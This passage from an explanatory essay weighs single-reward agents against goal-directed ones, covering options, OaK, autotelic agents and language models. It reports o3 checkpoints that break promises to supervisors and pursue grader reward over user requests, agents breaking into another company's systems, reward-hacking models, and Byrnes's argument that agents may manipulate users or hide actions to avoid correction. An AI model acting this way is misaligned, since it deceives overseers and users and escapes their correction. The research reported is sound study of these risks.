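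Their method changes what a model believes about the grader and measures how its behaviour responds. They make two copies of the model. The first trains on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts, in a world where the grader prefers one option and another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. For the second copy, the preferences are the other way round. If $R$ is how often a copy picks option $f$, the measure is

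$$R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

A positive result means the model's behaviour follows the grader's preference. The test needs an opposing authority because a model that aims only to satisfy users might treat the grader's preference as evidence of what users like. Højmark and colleagues kept the preferences out of the prompt because models often treat such prompts as a likely test and choose what they predict the tester wants to see.

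They applied the method to checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then can't complete its coding task without breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
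|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to this 87% rate before any of the extra training, so the invented documents didn't teach it to break the promise. The belief that the grader rewards honesty produced the larger change. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model can falsify a report to regulators, and in neutral choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader during training, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

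To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model to please the grader, the user or the company's leadership. In most tests, the method correctly identified the authority each version was trained to please, but the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with rewards that could be earned by cheating on coding tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15, compared with 2.

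This is good evidence that training on reward can make a model more responsive to what it expects the grader to reward, as Christiano predicted. But the evidence comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short tasks, and the extra training might have changed more than the intended beliefs. It also doesn't show whether reward is the model's ultimate aim, because a model might satisfy the grader to protect some other aim.

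Other evidence supports the same conclusion. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2026 that o3 and newer models reasoned more about rewards, grading and oversight as capabilities training went on. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model could see a hint about which kind of number would earn a reward. It followed the hint when the label was "reward" and, increasingly, when it was "score" or "grade", but not when it was "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't obeying every hint. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation was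 scoring them.

But not all the odd behaviour of reward-trained models looks like the pursuit of reward. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 essay that prompted a long argument between its author and one of Højmark's co-authors, distinguishes flexible reward pursuit from habits that past reward instilled. A model that overstates its success may have learned to do so because it impressed graders. If the model were pursuing approval, it should stop once a user makes clear that they dislike the overstatement. The essay's author finds that Claude Opus readily agrees that the user dislikes it, then keeps doing it. Turner's account predicts this, since the habit outlasts the reward that produced it. The author accepts that models also adapt to what they think a grader wants, so the disagreement is mostly about how much everyday misbehaviour each process explains. The co-author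 thinks the essay relies too heavily on personal experience.

### Whether stating the goal avoids the problem

The agent in the coin game had no input that could have corrected it. Training it with the instruction "get the coin" might not help, because the agent can ignore an instruction that is the same in every level. If the instruction varies between "get the coin" and "get the key", with the coin always on the right and the key always on the left, the agent has to use the instruction. But it can still respond reliably to both instructions while misreading them as "go right" and "go left".

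Some ways of stating a goal leave less room for the agent to learn a different one. When goals are target states, hindsight relabelling gives the agent practice in telling many of them apart. Sentences are harder because they can combine words in ways that never came up in training. Davidson and Gureckis cite an agent that followed instructions about unfamiliar objects but failed on unfamiliar negations. An agent that has learned to approach whatever colour is in its instruction will follow "find the green ball" correctly, but will approach the red ball when told to "avoid the red ball".

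The agent's design can help it follow unfamiliar instructions. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2021), in *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This*, study agents that receive instructions in temporal logic, and cite evidence that network architecture is a key factor in whether such agents can do this. Davidson and Gureckis credit León's group with an approach that handles negation successfully.

Agents that set their own targets can also competently pursue a target that makes no sense. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with planners that generate intermediate targets, some of which may be impossible to reach or may not exist. It proposes a separate component that estimates whether the agent could reach each target, so that the agent can reject the bad ones. This protects against impossible targets, but it would not correct an agent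 that takes "coin" to mean the right-hand end, because the agent can easily reach that end.

Language models show that an agent can also understand a stated goal and not pursue it. In an example from OpenAI, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray piece of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Wording the request more clearly would not have helped. OpenAI chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't indicate how often models behave this way.

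Stated goals make such failures easier to find. A tester can keep the situation the same, change only the instruction and see whether the behaviour changes in the right way. Correcting the failures still takes more training, which requires judging whether the agent did what the instruction meant. If the goal is a target state, a program can do this by comparing that state with the one the agent reached. For "fix the bug" or "keep your promise", a person or a grader has to judge, and the agent may again learn to satisfy the judge instead of the instruction.

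## Agent designs that combine a reward with goals

An agent can have both a single reward and many goals. The reward determines which outcomes count as better, while the goals divide the work into parts the agent can learn or convey what a particular user wants. Several current designs combine the two in this way, differing mainly in whether the agent or a user chooses the goals and how much the reward controls that choice.

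### Skills with a stopping rule

Giving an agent intermediate goals is an old idea. In feudal reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1993, a manager inside the agent sets goals and a worker carries them out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this and other early schemes for splitting up long tasks, and warns that a split helps only if the parts are meaningful.

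Sutton, Precup and Singh, who later co-wrote "Reward Is Enough", introduced options, the most common formal version of skills, in 1999. An option consists of a policy $\pi$ and a stopping rule $\beta(s)$, which gives the probability of stopping in state $s$. For example, "walk to the door" is an option whose policy heads for the door and whose stopping probability is 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere.

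Options make planning easier because an agent can learn a model that predicts the reward collected during a whole skill and the state where the skill ends. With two options that each last ten moves, a planner looking 20 moves ahead compares only four sequences, instead of more than a million sequences of single moves.

A designer can write the agent's options by hand, or the agent can learn them by solving smaller tasks, such as reaching a doorway by the shortest path. Such a task is a goal in the ordinary sense, and it is usually defined without reference to the reward the agent is ultimately trying to maximise.

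### Subtasks that respect the reward

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose keeping that reward in the subtask and adding a bonus for stopping in the right kind of state. They describe a state by a list of features, $x_1(s), x_2(s), \dots$, and estimate its value as a weighted sum, $\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}(s)$. In the subtask for feature $i$, the agent looks for the option that maximises

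$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{K} \gamma^{j-1} R_j + \gamma^{K-1} z^i(S_K)\right]$$

where $K$ is the step at which the option stops and $R_j$ is the ordinary reward. The stopping value is

$$z^i(s) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}(s) - w_i x_i(s) + \bar{w}^i x_i(s)$$

A state's stopping value is its estimated value with the feature's current weight $w_i$ replaced by a higher one, $\bar{w}^i$. Suppose a state has an estimated value of 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from a feature with $x_i = 1$ and $w_i = 0.2$. If $\bar{w}^i = 1$, the stopping value is $0.5 - 0.2 + 1 = 1.3$, so stopping there brings a bonus of 0.8. The option stops wherever the stopping value is at least as high as the estimated value of continuing.

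Without the bonus, the subtask would be almost the same as the main task, and solving it would add nothing. The higher weight is one the feature has when it is most valuable. For example, an umbrella is worth little on most days, but an agent that has learned how to fetch one is ready for the days when it is needed. Sutton and colleagues see no point in a subtask for a feature whose weight never changes.

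One experiment compared two options in a grid of 72 cells, split into two rooms with a doorway between them. Reaching the goal in the far room gives a reward of 1, and each step into a patch between the start and the doorway gives a reward of −1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best route goes around the patch and has a value of $0.99^{17} \approx 0.843$. The shortest-path option goes straight through the patch to the doorway, while the reward-respecting option goes around it because, with a bonus weight of 1, the penalty for even a single step in the patch is about as large as the most it can gain by reaching the doorway.

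Planning with the reward-respecting option was much faster than planning with only single moves. Planning with the shortest-path option was slower than with single moves, perhaps because the planner had to evaluate the extra option in every state but seldom used it. Planning was still fast with a bonus weight of 10, but at a weight of 100, the option meant to respect reward also went through the patch.

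A second test used four rooms with four doorways, and the agent's moves went in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time:

| Type of option | What the agent maximised to learn it | Planning speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-respecting | Task reward plus a bonus at a doorway | Fastest |
| Shortest-path | −1 per step until a doorway | Second |
| Eigenoptions | A signal derived from the layout of the rooms | Third |
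| Option-critic | Task reward alone | Slowest |

The last row is the most relevant to the dispute about reward. The option-critic method learns its options from the task reward without separate goals, and it rarely produced four distinct, useful skills. Reward plus a goal did better than either alone. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the option-critic also learned only about the states it usually visited, while the planner drew on states from all over the grid. Single moves alone eventually reached slightly higher estimated values than any of the options, but Sutton and colleagues think the difference may not be significant. The worlds were also very small, and the researchers, rather than the agent, picked the doorways as the features to attain.

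### The OaK architecture

OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's design for an agent that picks the features itself. It belongs to a research programme that Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) set out in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, in which a long-lived agent learns to predict and control its inputs, above all a single scalar reward. MIT CSAIL's announcement of a talk by Sutton lists five steps by which the agent builds its abstractions:

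1. Create a new feature.
2. Pose the subproblem of attaining that feature.
3. Learn an option that solves the subproblem.
4. Learn a model of what the option leads to.
5. Plan with the model.

A kitchen robot might start with a feature for touching a handle and learn a skill for it. That skill makes it easier to discover a feature for an open drawer, and later one for a laid table. The agent runs all the steps at once while learning to maximise its reward. According to a summary of Sutton's 2025 talk by the blogger galtay, the agent ranks its features, creates subproblems only for the high-ranking ones, and tracks how useful everything has been.

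Sutton wants the agent to do this for itself because the world is too big for designers to prepare the right abstractions in advance, as he said in an MIT lecture (The Tech, 2026). In a July 2026 speech, he called for letting the agent define all of its own subproblems. *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton* (Hu, 2026), a Chinese news report on the speech, also gives his example of a question that a good model of the world should be able to answer: "If I take this job, will I be happy?"

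OaK is consistent with much of what advocates of goals say. The agent has many goals, each with its own value function, and it learns its model of the world from everything it observes. Sutton told Patel that reward is a small but crucial part of that model. But the agent generates all the goals itself, and a single reward still determines which of them are worth having. The outline includes no way for a user to give the agent a goal. A user would have to change the reward, or be someone in the agent's world whom it has a reason to listen to.

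Sutton acknowledges that nobody can build the whole design yet. The main obstacle is continual learning. A neural network that keeps learning tends to overwrite what it knew and gradually loses its ability to learn, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*. OaK also requires meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) explains that every weight in the network is supposed to have its own step size, which the agent adjusts from experience. In the 2025 talk, Sutton rated the steps from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". According to Hu, Sutton thinks artificial general intelligence may take another five, ten or even 20 years.

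On 13 July 2026, Sutton and Khurram Javed announced that they were leaving John Carmack's company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need new ideas rather than adjustments. Oak Lab eventually wants to build a trillion-parameter agent that keeps learning while running on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. In an interview on Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton described the overwriting problem as "totally curable". The published evidence for OaK so far covers only parts of the design. In the gridworld experiments, for example, Sutton and colleagues ran the steps one after another. The evidence doesn't show that an agent can find useful features on its own, which the other steps depend on.

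### Agents that invent their own goals

Other researchers let the agent set goals without any task reward. Colas, Karch and colleagues call such agents autotelic, meaning that they learn to represent, generate, select and pursue their own goals. The agent might imagine a target arrangement of blocks, try to build it, and use its own function to check how close it came. This function provides a reward for each goal, so methods such as hindsight relabelling work as usual.

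The agent needs some way to choose what to practise, since most goals it could generate are either trivial or impossible. One common method is to choose goals by learning progress, which is how quickly the agent's success rate is improving. Suppose that over the last hundred attempts the agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% at stacking two blocks, but stayed at 99% for touching one and at 0% for stacking ten. It should practise stacking two. When that rate levels off, it should move on, perhaps to stacking three blocks if that has become feasible.

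*Subjective functions* (2025) proposes, more broadly, that an agent derive its goals from a higher-order objective that depends on features of the agent itself instead of an outside task. Its worked example is expected prediction error, which favours goals whose pursuit would surprise the agent. Pure noise never stops being surprising, so an agent with this kind of objective might watch a flickering screen indefinitely. An objective based on learning progress avoids this, because the agent can't get better at predicting noise.

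One could still describe an autotelic agent as maximising a single reward, its own progress. Sutton partly agrees with this approach. When Patel asked him what a general agent's reward should be, he said that it is arbitrary but should include a component for understanding the environment better. An OaK agent, however, should eventually stop working on a feature that never helps it get reward, whereas an autotelic agent may become very good at arranging blocks in ways that nobody will ever want. Learning such skills is wasteful if the task is known in advance, but it could be valuable preparation if it isn't.

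### Rewards that users guide

Having many goals does not by itself make either kind of agent do what a user asks. Silver and Sutton take up this problem in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), where they forecast that agents will learn mostly from their own experience instead of human data. They restate the 2021 argument but concede that pursuing a single reward "does not on the surface appear" to give people a general-purpose AI they can steer.

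One proposal lets users guide which measured signals make up the reward. These signals are called grounded because they come from the consequences of an action in the world, rather than from a person's opinion of the action beforehand. A judge who reads a cake recipe can only guess how good the cake will be, but someone who eats the cake can report the result. Judging actions in advance also prevents an agent from discovering anything its judges don't already appreciate.

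In their sketch, a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and with the environment, and outputs one number. If the user says "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps:

$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{sleep} + w_2 \cdot \text{steps} - w_3 \cdot \text{resting heart rate}$$

If the user later reports being exhausted, the network can lower $w_2$. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, where the top level optimises the user's satisfaction and the lower level optimises the measured signals. A little human feedback could then guide much more learning from data that no one has to label.

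This is a goal-conditioned agent in which the stated goal selects the reward. The design allows for people's need to say what they want, and for the possibility that their first attempt at a reward may be wrong. In a footnote, however, Silver and Sutton note that the design can still be described with a single reward, by treating the user's feedback as the overall reward and the measured signals as something the agent constructs to maximise it.

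In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful agents may well learn from experience but thinks this proposal would fail dangerously. He points out that an agent could raise the fitness reward by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker or by forcing the user to exercise. An agent helping someone learn Spanish might bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to coerce or manipulate the user into expressing satisfaction.

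Byrnes thinks that letting the weights change doesn't solve this. If the network can choose any combination of 100 signals, but every combination rewards something terrible when a capable agent maximises it, a sophisticated way of choosing doesn't help. Treating the feedback as the only reward, as in the footnote, still gives the agent an incentive to manipulate the feedback. Byrnes adds that an agent that plans with a learned value function may pursue something other than the reward anyway, and he sees no reason to expect this error to cancel out the error in the reward.

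Silver and Sutton say that signs of human concern could prompt a change to the reward before a paperclip maximiser used up the Earth's resources, although they acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes accepts that people can correct today's agents by watching what goes wrong and changing the reward. He expects this method to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it, for instance by hiding what it is doing.

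The proposal depends on the agent leaving the correction process alone. If it does, adjustable rewards are a clear improvement on fixed ones. But nothing in the 2025 sketch gives the agent a reason to, and the proposal is designed for agents that plan over months or years, which are the most able to interfere. Giving the agent only short-term goals would reduce the danger but also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton regard as a main benefit. Byrnes's claim that every combination of signals would be disastrous is harder to assess. He supports it with examples and a reasonable challenge to propose a reward that he can't find a way to exploit, but these don't prove it.

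### Language models as a mixed case

Language-model agents combine the two approaches differently. They receive goals in words and reward as a scalar, but much of their ability comes from first learning to predict human text. A well-documented example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes an initial version, R1-Zero, that went from predicting text to reinforcement learning without any worked examples of reasoning in between.

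The model receives a question, such as a competition mathematics problem, and writes several answers. A program gives each one a reward for a correct final result, with a further reward for following the required format. Training then compares the answers to the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, the algorithm makes that answer more or less likely in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

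If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer gets $A = 1.73$ and each of the others gets $A = -0.58$, so the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the correct one. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so $A$ is 0 for each answer and the model learns nothing from the question.

During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although neither was rewarded directly. Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek's conclusion that it only had to provide "the right incentives". But R1-Zero also mixed languages, and its answers were hard to read. For the released model, DeepSeek therefore added curated examples, further training on a large set of selected answers,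 and rewards from models that score helpfulness and harmlessness.

Pretraining matters because it makes some early answers correct. If a model solves a problem 15% of the time, a batch of 16 answers has a 93% chance of including at least one correct answer. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the chance is about 0.002%. Patel suggested that imitation is a useful starting point for this reason. Sutton disagreed, arguing that prior knowledge has to be knowledge about what is right, and that predicting text does not define the right thing to say.

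In the notation for goal-conditioned policies, the question is the goal $g$ and the model is a policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$. The reward also depends on $g$, since "17" may be correct for one question and wrong for the next. This setup can be accurately described in terms of either goals or reward. Advocates of goals can point out that the model would be useless without the question, while advocates of reward can reply that all the questions share one reward, for answering correctly, and that the question is just part of what the model observes.

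Sutton told Patel that language models have no goals, and that predicting the next word doesn't count as one because it doesn't change the world. On his definition of a goal, this is a fair description of a network that has only learned to predict text. It doesn't fit a model trained like R1, because that training selects for bringing about a particular result. When Patel raised the models that won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton allowed that "they are in some way given that goal to find the proof". But he treated mathematics as a special case, in which a system only has to work out the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to learn facts about the physical world from experience.

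Richard Sutton has argued that ordinary generative AI can't do real science because it produces variations on its source material but can't judge which of them are good, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. In his view, the quality of its good output usually comes from the source material, and anything new it produces goes beyond what that material supports.

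If this is a claim about language models in general, mathematical results from 2026 refute it. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute-force search. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991. These results are new and correct, so they can't be credited entirely to the training text.

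Sutton's narrower point about pure generative AI holds up better. He said that discovery requires evaluating one's own variations as well as producing them. Training on checkable answers rewards a model for evaluating its variations, and an external proof checker can do some of the evaluation. The 2026 results are therefore consistent with his view that discovery needs a definition of success. They count against his view that language models are the wrong place to start, at least in mathematics, where checking is quick. They are weaker evidence about fields in which testing an idea takes a year of laboratory work, and they don't show that a model can keep learning for as long as it is in use.

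These results are encouraging but incomplete evidence for the 2021 hypothesis. Rewarding the models for correct answers led them to check their work, which the reward didn't specify, much as rewarding AlphaZero for winning led it to protect its king. However, the models learned language by predicting human-written text rather than by earning reward, so the results give little support to the conjecture that reinforcement learning alone could produce general intelligence.

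AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for formal mathematics, relied less on people. Silver and Sutton report that it started from about 100,000 formal proofs, which people had produced over many years, and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. Even so, it started with human work and covered only one domain.

Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is attempting a more direct test of the 2021 conjecture. It wants to build a system that would discover everything from basic movements to major intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, with no pretraining. Its investors Huang and Lin call this a "superlearner" in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. Success would be much stronger evidence for the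 conjecture than any language model can provide.
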